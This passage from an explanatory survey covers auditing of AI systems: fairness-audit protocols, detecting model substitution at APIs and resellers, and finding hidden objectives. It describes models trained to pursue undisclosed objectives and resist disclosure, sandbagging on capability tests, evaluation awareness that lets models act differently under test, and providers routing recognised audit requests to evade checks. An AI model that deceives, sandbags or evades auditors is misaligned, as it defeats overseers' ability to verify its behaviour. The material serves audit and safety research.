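Almost all of this improvement comes from the safety margin. Without it, the provider would change 10 answers out of 2,000, the same share as two out of 400, and a check question would be no more likely to hit a false answer. The longer list helps because the provider is unsure which answers count and therefore changes more than it needs to.

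The theorem probably overstates how many answers a clever provider would change, because it gives a sufficient number of changes rather than the smallest sufficient number. If approval rates are near one half, an ordinary calculation of sampling error gives a safety margin of about 7 points instead of 21. The provider would then change about 84 answers, and the same 20 check questions would catch it about 58% of the time, which is still a large improvement on 9.5%.

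Both calculations assume a tolerance larger than the safety margin, since a provider can't reduce its gap below zero. With a tolerance of 5 points, no set of false answers would let the provider pass 95% of the time. But even an honest provider whose model has no gap on the candidate set would fail this audit about a quarter of the time, because the sample is too small for such a strict limit. The auditor can make the test fairer with a larger sample, but this also makes the result easier for a dishonest provider to predict.

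Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to three datasets: Taiwanese credit-card customers, the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, and Twitter posts from a hate-speech collection. For each, they trained a model based on decision trees and measured its gap. They then calculated, without staging any attacks, how many answers a provider would have to change to hide half of that gap and how often check questions would expose the changes. The audit set was always half the candidate set, and the detection rates are for *q* = 0.8.

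| | Credit cards, by gender | COMPAS, by race | Twitter, by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap | 2.8 points | 16.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Candidate set | 13,500 | 2,778 | 36,450 |
| Changed answers, ordinary audit | 38 | 39 | 7 |
| Changed answers, R2esPIR | 152 | 156 | 26 |
| Detection with 20 check questions, ordinary audit | 8.6% | 36.5% | 0.6% |
| Detection with 20 check questions, R2esPIR | 16.6% | 60.1% | 1.1% |
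| Detection with 50 check questions, ordinary audit | 20.2% | 67.9% | 1.5% |
| Detection with 50 check questions, R2esPIR | 36.4% | 90.0% | 2.8% |

R2esPIR roughly doubles the detection rate for small numbers of check questions, but this result assumes that the provider removes its whole gap, when it needs to hide only half. The calculation makes this assumption because the theorem's safety margin was larger than the tolerance in all seven of the paper's comparisons. Removing the whole gap instead of half doubles the share of false answers.

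A provider that used the ordinary estimate of sampling error would make fewer changes. In the COMPAS comparison by race, it could have an 80% chance of passing with about 94 changes instead of 156. Twenty check questions would then catch it about 42% of the time. This is only slightly better than the ordinary audit's 36.5%, because an audit set that covers half the candidate set leaves the provider little uncertainty. The protocol should help more when the auditor samples a small part of a long list.

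The Twitter figures are low partly because there is little to hide and partly because the smaller language group makes up only 8% of the candidate set. At those rates, even with R2esPIR, the auditor would need about 1,200 check questions for a 50% chance of detection. The auditor can reduce the second problem by including more people from the smaller group in both the candidate set and the sample. Godinot and colleagues also suggest that the auditor could make the provider label the smaller group first. Any later changes would then have to be made to the larger group, where each one moves the approval rate less. They have not worked out this version, and the order of the requests might give the provider useful information.

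### Comparing the answers with private data

An auditor without a record of real decisions may still know the correct answers for some cases, such as whether customers repaid old loans. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* analyses how much protection such data gives. The auditor measures the share of the provider's answers that are wrong, and accuses the provider of manipulation if that share exceeds a threshold.

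The threshold has to allow for honest mistakes, so a dishonest provider can change some answers without being caught. Suppose the auditor has 400 past applications and tolerates 80 disagreements, and the lender's model gets 60 wrong. If the lender then changes six answers to reduce its gap from 8 points to 5, it has at most 66 wrong answers, or fewer if some of the changes correct mistakes. That is still under the threshold, so the auditor doesn't notice.

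The auditor also has to keep the data secret, because a public dataset offers no protection against a provider determined to cheat. The paper proves that a provider who knows the labels and the threshold can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, as long as such answers exist. If none existed, the auditor could declare the provider unfair without asking any questions.

If the labels are secret, the provider's best plan is to make its answers fair while changing as few of them as possible. Developers already have software for this, because methods for repairing an unfair model solve the same mathematical problem. A dishonest provider can apply one of these methods only to the audit answers and leave the model its customers use unchanged.

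How often the auditor catches this depends on the distance between the correct answers and the nearest set of answers with no gap. If the correct answers already have no gap, then under the paper's theory the auditor can't detect the manipulation, because making the answers fairer doesn't push them away from the labels. If the distance is as large as the threshold, the auditor catches every manipulation. Between these cases, the paper calculates a probability by assuming that all models within the threshold are equally likely. Real models are unlikely to be spread so evenly, so this probability is a rough guide at best.

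The experiments used Minnesota census records to predict whether a person had a job, and photographs of celebrities to predict features such as a smile. The researchers adapted four fairness-repair methods for cheating and measured how large a gap each could hide. Without a detection threshold, the hidden gap was often 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then set the threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained, and varied the audit size from 100 to 5,000 cases.

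For smile recognition, the gap that a provider could hide shrank towards zero as the audit grew. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models make few mistakes and the threshold can be strict. In the other three cases, including both tests on the employment data, the provider could still hide part of its gap even in the largest audits, although the threshold was so strict that an honest provider with a less accurate model would exceed it. More data can't solve this when the outcome is hard to predict. Lending and hiring probably resemble the employment task more than smile recognition.

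In the experiments, the provider had the advantage of seeing all the questions before answering any. R2esPIR reduces that advantage because the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will retrieve or can check. An auditor can combine the two methods by scattering its labelled cases through the candidate set. Records of what the service told its customers would still be better evidence than correct answers, because the auditor would not have to allow for ordinary errors, among which the provider could hide altered answers.

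### What the regulator would have to secure

R2esPIR assumes that a regulator can impose the protocol on the provider. The Japanese regulators were in a much weaker position because they were using a search tool that Meta had designed and could alter. Meta later changed it so that searches showed only active advertisements by default.

Secret searches alone would not have solved their problem, because Meta could try to guess the keywords without seeing a regulator's query, as it did with its lists for other countries. Check questions would not have helped either, because the library's answers were accurate and the advertisements really were gone. A random sample from a large list of all advertisements would have worked better, since Meta could have reliably improved the result only by removing scams across the whole list.

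The choice of the list matters just as much for a classifier. In R2esPIR, either side can propose the list of candidates. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026), a short opinion article, cites earlier research in which a platform could select a dataset that passed a fairness test and still looked representative. The auditor couldn't detect the selection, even though it knew the real distribution of the data. A provider that proposes the list could select cases in the same way before labelling any of them. The auditor should therefore draw up the list itself, or obtain records that let it check where the provider's cases came from.

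Le Merrer and Tredan argue that auditors have paid too little attention to the conflict of interest with the companies they examine. Each fact an auditor relies on, such as the type of model or the source of its training data, makes the audit more efficient but gives the company another thing to lie about. They recommend that auditors rely on as few such facts as possible and verify the ones they do use by outside means, for example with a legal right to inspect data on the company's servers. R2esPIR relies on few such facts. It works with any type of classifier, and its proofs extend to other measures of fairness, such as equal opportunity. But its cryptography doesn't show that the answers in the table are true, so those still need to be verified by outside means.

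The simplest way for a lender to exploit this is to train a second, fair model, label the entire candidate set with it and keep using the unfair one for customers. The fair model's answers would be consistent with one another, the digest would be valid and almost any reasonably large sample would show a small gap. If the fair model predicted repayment about as well as the unfair one, the auditor's private labels would not expose the substitution either.

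Check questions taken from the live service could expose a lender that answers the audit with a fairer model than the one it uses on customers. To remove an 8-point gap between 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the fair model has to decide at least 80 cases differently. If the auditor knows the real decisions in 20 randomly chosen cases and the lender can't recognise those cases, the auditor will catch the lender at least 56% of the time. With 100 such cases, the auditor would almost certainly catch it. A regulator with the power to inspect a random selection of the lender's decision records could get these cases without using the API.

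These records describe the model that made those decisions. If the lender replaces it after the audit, the digest still matches the old table and the check questions still have the right answers. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence of which model the lender is using for its customers.

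## Checking which model an API is serving

Even without records from the live service, auditors can sometimes check which language model customers are getting, because several companies often sell access to the same model. If the developer has published the model's weights (*open weights*), an auditor can run a copy and compare its replies with those from a company's API.

The replies may differ because the company wants to save money. *Quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer bits, makes a model cheaper to run and slightly changes its replies. In *model substitution*, the company secretly serves a different model from the one it advertises, usually a cheaper one.

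### Comparing two sets of replies

Language models normally choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so even an honest API rarely gives the same long reply twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole sets of replies. Their method is a *two-sample test*, which asks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. It measures the distance between the reference model's distribution *P* and the API's distribution *Q* by the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

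MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z′*)] − 2 E[*k*(*y*, *z*)].

Here *y* and *y′* are two replies from the reference model, *z* and *z′* are two replies from the API, and all four answer the same prompt. The kernel *k* measures how similar two replies are. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions where both replies have the same token. If the API serves the reference model, its replies resemble the reference replies as much as the reference replies resemble each other, and the MMD is zero apart from sampling error.

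Suppose the prompt is "She drove to work in", and the auditor collects four two-word replies from each side:

| Reference model | API |
|---|---|
| her car | a car |
| her car | a van |
| her van | a van |
| her truck | a truck |

The reference replies form six pairs. Every pair shares "her" and one pair also shares "car", which makes 7 matches, or 7/6 per pair. The API's replies also average 7/6 matches per pair. Of the 16 pairs with one reference reply and one API reply, 5 have a word in common. The estimated MMD is 7/6 + 7/6 − 2 × 5/16, or about 1.71.

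To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor recalculates the MMD for each of the 70 ways to split the eight replies into two groups of four. If both sets of replies came from the same model, every split would be equally likely. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped reach 1.71, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With hundreds of replies there are too many splits to list, so the auditor tries a random selection.

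A kernel that counted only identical replies would give an MMD of 1/3 here. Fourteen of the 70 splits reach that value, so the p-value would be 0.2 and the auditor would have no convincing evidence of a difference. The problem is worse for long replies, which are rarely identical.

### The first survey of commercial APIs

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered. They used 25 prompts from Wikipedia articles in five languages and collected an average of 10 replies per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. The median *power*, the probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% across quantized and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text.) The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It almost always detected a switch to an entirely different model, although it missed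 switches between some pairs of models in Meta's Llama family about a quarter of the time.

"Model Equality Testing" reports tests from summer 2024 on 31 endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models from one of nine companies. An endpoint counted as different only if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven of the 31 (35%) did. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

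All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but this doesn't show that Perplexity substituted another model. The sample replies were less varied than those from Meta's weights, and a different sampling setting could also explain that. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider received the results before publication.

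### Providers that try to avoid detection

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated a provider that knew about the test and sent only some requests to a quantized model. When 20% of the replies came from that model, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. For smaller models, the power was usually close to 5% even when every reply came from the quantized version. That is far below the median power in the 2024 paper, so the test's sensitivity must depend heavily on the model and the test conditions.

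Other methods that use only text were no better at detecting quantization. Classifiers that tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy were only about 50% accurate at telling quantized versions from the originals, which is no better than guessing. Benchmark scores were also close, with Llama-3 70B scoring 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scoring 77.8%. Asking a model for its name revealed at best its model family, and a provider can change the answer with a *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before the user's message.

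Cai and colleagues got a much stronger signal from *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible tokens. Almost any change to the weights changes these values. But the auditor needs grey-box access to see them, and 4 of the 11 providers in Cai and colleagues' March 2025 comparison did not return any.

### Watching for silent changes

A provider can also change a model after an audit without announcing it, just as a social network can change its recommendation algorithm in the middle of a study. To notice this, the auditor compares an API with its own earlier replies, which requires no copy of the weights but does require frequent tests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made such monitoring cheap. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in return and record the log probabilities of the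 likeliest tokens. After repeating this at two different times, they calculate

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ | *āᵢ*(1) − *āᵢ*(2) |,

where *āᵢ*(1) and *āᵢ*(2) are the average log probabilities of token *i* at the two times and *n* is the number of tokens. Splitting the replies at random, as before, gives a p-value.

On small models that the researchers had altered slightly, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the 2024 test and 50% for guessing. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146.

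The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, where users might expect more stability. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), avoids the need for them by using *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. It relies on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. If one token's raw score exceeds the other's by *d*, the model chooses it over the other with probability

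1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose the tokens start out tied and a small update raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1 the probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and the auditor would need well over 100,000 replies to notice. At temperature 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, so a handful of replies is usually enough. Exact ties should be extremely rare in theory, but computers round numbers, and the researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

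If two tokens are tied, an unchanged model will still return the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore used up to five prompts per endpoint, with three replies to each, and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, they found eight such changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model.

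### Resellers

Customers who buy through an unofficial reseller have even less assurance, because they may not know where it sends their requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developers do not offer them. The services appeared in 187 research papers, so any substitution of a different model could also have distorted published results.

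The researchers tested eight models at each of three of the services, or 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a *fingerprinting* tool that compares a model's replies to chosen questions with those of known models and picks the closest match. At 11 endpoints (45.8%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At two services, the replies from "GPT-5" most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Three more endpoints matched the advertised model, but their replies were unusually far from that model's known replies.

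These figures don't show that resellers cheated at 11 endpoints. In four cases the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to supply that. LLMmap can also only identify models on a fixed list, so it would match an unlisted model to the closest one on the list. In a controlled trial with three honest and three dishonest endpoints, it missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time. The corresponding rates in the 2024 test were 18.7% and 4.7%.

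An endpoint can pass the fingerprint test and still give much worse answers than the official API. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. LLMmap still identified the model correctly at all three. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use simpler questions that ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. They repeat each of five such questions 50 times. Models differ in how often they choose each option, so the auditor can compare the frequencies with those from a trusted endpoint. In controlled tests on 16 models, the method detected most substitutions, including switches between models in the same family. For the four models in the cost analysis,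 more than 99.5% of the verdicts were correct, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

An auditor can also use the frequencies to estimate how often a reseller substitutes another model. Suppose the advertised model chooses 7 in 60% of its replies and the substitute chooses it in 20%. If the reseller sends a quarter of requests to the substitute, 7 should come up in 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of replies. An auditor who sees 7 in 50% of replies can therefore estimate that a quarter of requests went to the substitute. But with only 50 replies, the margin of error on that 50% is about 14 percentage points, too large to tell it from 60% reliably. In simulations, Miao and colleagues got more accurate estimates by using more requests.

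### Innocent explanations

A low p-value shows that two endpoints behave differently, but not why. Computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on the hardware, the software and which other customers' requests the server is processing at the same time. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several APIs and to their own copies of two models with random token selection switched off, and the replies never matched exactly.

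Faults can have larger effects. According to Chauvin and colleagues, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The system prompt can also change while the weights stay the same. This happened three times in 2025 to the version of Grok on the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes to an endpoint's settings could make some models fail their test.

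Quantization is harder to classify. Cai and colleagues count it as substitution if the provider doesn't disclose it, since the customer pays for the full model. Gao and colleagues accepted 16-bit weights because they are common. An auditor can extend that approach by choosing beforehand which versions are acceptable, collecting reference replies from each, and reporting a violation only if the API's replies differ from all of them. A close match with a particular cheaper model would be stronger evidence of substitution than a difference alone, especially if the match held across several sets of questions.

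### Closed models and recognised auditors

All of these tests for substitution need reference replies that the auditor can trust. For a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, those replies have to come from the developer's own API. They are good enough for testing a reseller, but not for testing the developer independently. If OpenAI had served a quantized model from the start, the reference replies would also come from that model, and the test would find no difference. The auditor can still watch for later changes. Chauvin and colleagues found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints in 2025, which suggests that those models were stable but doesn't show whether they were the ones OpenAI had described.

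Even a perfect reference doesn't help if the provider recognises the auditor, because it can send suspected audit requests to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. If it recognises every audit request, *P* and *Q* are identical on all the auditor's prompts, and no number of replies will reveal the substitution. The cheap tests are particularly easy to recognise, because few ordinary customers send the letter "x" every hour or ask for a random colour 50 times. A provider can also block a test without recognising the auditor. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out the one-token test there but not on OpenAI's own API.

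Miao and colleagues' test offers some protection if the provider recognises only some of the questions. It combines the p-values *pⱼ* from *J* questions with the formula

*T* = (1/*J*) Σ tan( π(½ − *pⱼ*) ),

where *T* is now the test statistic, and a small p-value adds a very large number to the sum. If four questions give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005, so one unrecognised question can be enough to expose the substitution.

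Audit prompts are harder for a provider to recognise when they look like ordinary work. The 2024 test can use such prompts because it works with any prompts, including a customer's own, but it needs many more tokens than the cheap tests. Hiding the questions with R2esPIR would not stop the provider from keeping a separate model for audits. Cai and colleagues consider attestation from a secure enclave the most robust remedy, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

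## Finding a hidden objective with and without access to the weights

An auditor who knows which language model an API serves still has to find out how that model behaves. The model may have a *hidden objective*, an aim it pursues without disclosing it. For example, it might favour one country's interests, but only in discussions of foreign policy. A hidden objective is harder to audit than a demographic parity gap because the auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for.

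In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model on documents about flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's replies during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws without disclosing this. The resulting model tended to write in ways it had learned reward models score highly.

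Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and the fourth could only query the model through an API. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the first three teams found the hidden objective and the API team did not. The successful teams used the training data, the model's replies to unusual prompts, and *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations into interpretable features. The API team could also try unusual prompts, but it couldn't search the documents that had taught the model about reward models.

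This is weak evidence that auditors need the weights. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, it would be the API team a quarter of the time. The other three teams had both the weights and the training data, and the data may have helped them more. All four teams studied the same model, so the result might have been different for an objective that was easier to notice in conversation.

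### A test with 56 models

People can't search again for an answer they already know, so repeating such an experiment requires new teams. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent as the investigator, which let them run thousands of searches. They gave each of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as slightly preferring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

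The researchers trained four models to have each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to disclose it. They taught the behaviour with either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. One way of training against disclosure worked better than the other.

The investigator was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run it questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if another language model graded any of the guesses as correct. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs per model for each set.

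The basic set allowed only ordinary chat, including system prompts. Each of the other 12 added one tool. Three of these tools change how the auditor queries the model. With *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. With *text completion*, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a message. With *user persona sampling*, which Marks and colleagues introduced, the model writes the user's next message, which may contain information it has learned not to give in its own replies. The researchers also built a version of each in which a second language model generates many different prompts for the tool.

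| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user persona sampling, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| User persona sampling, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

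The last row is a *steering* tool, one of five white-box tools. Steering adds a pattern to the model's activations to push its replies in some direction. A second steering tool pushed the model towards confessing. The other three were sparse autoencoders; the *logit lens*, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words; and *activation oracles*, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The three best query tools all did better overall than any of the five white-box tools.

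The white-box tools helped with only one of the four kinds of model. Among models with the weaker training against disclosure, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that had learned from documents, but the rate stayed at about 34% for those that had learned from demonstrations. Among models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points for those that had learned from documents and 3.8 points for those that had learned from demonstrations. Across all 56 models, these gains and losses roughly cancel out.

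An extra tool can make an investigation worse by distracting the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The agent could also miss the meaning of good evidence. Given impossible programming problems, one model wrote answers to fit specific test cases and presented them as complete solutions. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

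The white-box tools did help in some cases. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. For one of these, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 runs with prefilling or text completion when a second model supplied the prompts. For the models that praised only Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. User persona sampling with a second model's prompts found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because these models invented messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

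These results compare particular tools more than levels of access. An auditor with the weights can also use every query tool, including the one that succeeded 58% of the time. The three tools that interpret activations used a fixed list of 50 general prompts, so the agent couldn't use them to investigate whatever looked suspicious. A skilled person might get more from them than a small language model did.

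The best query tools also need more access than an ordinary customer has. Text completion and user persona sampling depend on control over the hidden markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. A chat service usually adds these markers itself, so an outside auditor might need the provider's permission to use these tools. A regulator that requires "black-box access" without specifying control over the markers could get a result closer to the 35.5% in the first row.

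No tool helped much with the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against disclosure. The average success rate was 22.2%, and the best tool improved on ordinary chat by only 2.1 percentage points. Models that develop an aim by accident during training may be harder still to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues note that deliberately training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it in ways that researchers can often detect.

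### When some models have nothing to hide

AuditBench always gave the agent something to find and did not penalise it for nine wrong guesses out of ten. A real auditor also has to avoid accusing a provider whose model is fine. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included this problem in an experiment run by the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. *Sandbagging* means that a model conceals what it can do, for example by deliberately scoring badly on a test of dangerous capabilities.

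One group of researchers prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. A second group of three or four people had to identify them. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use *probes*, simple classifiers for detecting a concept such as deception in a model's activations. They classified one model correctly, but missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three others. In the second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. They classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than tossing a coin for each model would do on average.

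Fine-tuning was more useful than that score suggests. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the innocent models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who only needs to know how capable a model is can use the higher score either way. Taylor and colleagues caution that models which learn to sandbag in some other way may not respond to fine-tuning so easily. They had only one team of auditors, so they don't estimate a general detection rate.

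The team had probes in the first phase, so it was not a black-box audit. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the team had trouble judging when to trust them. The experiment is therefore clearer support for letting auditors fine-tune than for letting them look at activations. A provider can offer fine-tuning through an API without handing over the weights.

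### How much access an auditor needs

Before any of these experiments, Casper and colleagues had argued that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. One of their main reasons is that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. So although queries can reveal a failure, a finite number of them can't rule one out without further assumptions.

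Casper and colleagues add that an auditor who sees only outputs can't study a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the filter might be easy to remove. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this, because language models often explain their own decisions inaccurately.

They expect white-box access to provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot gives liberals and conservatives different answers. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples in which the answers don't differ. Access to the model's activations would let the auditor train a classifier on them to predict whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier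 could do this, the model would have no basis for treating the two differently.

It is hard to show that no classifier could detect the information, because it may be present in a form that the auditor's classifier misses. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect, and the probes in the sandbagging experiment had similar problems two years later.

Cen and Alur (2024) conclude in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access to the trained model. Models that share training data, a training procedure or a network design can still behave very differently. Information about any of these may suggest a problem, but only answers from the trained model show how that particular model behaves. Auditors can also reuse their questions when the provider changes the model's design.

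To decide how much more access to grant, Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test. They write the requirement as a function *g* of the model *f*, with *g*(*f*) ≤ 0 for a model that complies. If a regulator allows a demographic parity gap of 5 points, *g*(*f*) is the gap minus 5 points. The auditor then tests

H₀: *g*(*f*) ≤ 0 against H₁: *g*(*f*) > 0,

and presumes that the model complies until the evidence is strong enough to reject H₀. The auditor also has to choose an acceptable rate of false accusations and state some assumptions, such as which applicants the lender usually sees. If the available evidence could never lead the auditor to reject H₀ for a model that breaks the rule, the auditor needs more access.

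A regulator can also presume that the model breaks the rule unless the test shows otherwise. Suppose an auditor tests 200 women and 200 men, with approval rates near one half, and finds a gap of 3 points. With 95% confidence, the true gap could be as high as 11 points. On this evidence, the lender passes if presumed compliant and fails if presumed non-compliant. If the gap is still 3 points with 4,800 people per group, the upper limit falls to 4.7 points and the lender passes under either presumption. Presuming non-compliance therefore gives an honest lender a reason to offer the auditor more data, while presuming compliance rewards a lender for offering as little as possible.

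Cen and Alur apply this to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules require enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify which presumption applies. A test can produce significant evidence against the presumption but never in favour of it. If the law presumes that a tool is fair and the tool is fair, more data won't produce a significant result, except by chance.

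The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not enough for every audit, because it reveals nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices. Their example is Facebook, whose ranking formula around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The weighting unintentionally promoted emotional posts, and the company didn't notice until 2019. An auditor with access to the formula could have questioned it much earlier.

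A provider can falsify its answers or keep a separate model for auditors, so Cen and Alur go too far when they claim that black-box audit results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. They themselves mention manipulation as a problem for future work.

For questions about average behaviour, the evidence favours Cen and Alur. An auditor who gets honest answers and has a representative sample can measure an approval gap to within 2 percentage points with 9,600 queries, and seeing the weights wouldn't make the sample more representative. Hiring audits under Local Law 144 are of this type because they measure rates.

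A hidden objective is a different kind of question because the behaviour may be rare. If a model shows it in a fraction *p* of the prompts an auditor might send, the chance that *n* random prompts all miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 prompts, an auditor who sends 9,600 queries has a 38% chance of missing it. The auditor may also see the behaviour without recognising it, since one biased answer about foreign policy looks much like an ordinary mistake. Casper and colleagues are right that passing a query-based audit gives limited assurance. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports an example in which such audits missed a model's secret loyalty unless the auditor knew whom the model favoured.

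But AuditBench gives little support to the further claim that looking inside the model solves this problem today. Well-designed queries found more hidden behaviours than the white-box tools did, and both did badly on the hardest models. White-box access has a better record at revealing what a model can do, because fine-tuning brought out the abilities that two models had concealed. To find out why a model has some aim, an auditor would probably learn most from its training data, which is outside-the-box access. These experiments are a reason to give auditors more than an API for such questions, although the extra access that helped most often did not involve looking at the weights.

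### Models that recognise a test

Another difficulty for query-based audits is that a language model, unlike a credit scorecard, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Hiding the audit questions from the company doesn't prevent it, because the model still receives them.

Suppose a model helps with harmful requests in 5% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 45% of an auditor's tests, the auditor will observe harmful help in only about 2.8% of the tests (0.55 × 5%). The error could also go the other way if a model behaves worse in a test because it has recognised that its actions have no real consequences.

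In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript from real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

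The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The scores also depend on which model produced the transcripts, because all the models tended to judge conversations with Claude as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models. Li and colleagues could only partly correct for this.

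This test measures what a model can recognise when someone asks. Developers more often report how frequently a model mentions a test unprompted in its written reasoning, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models:

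| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

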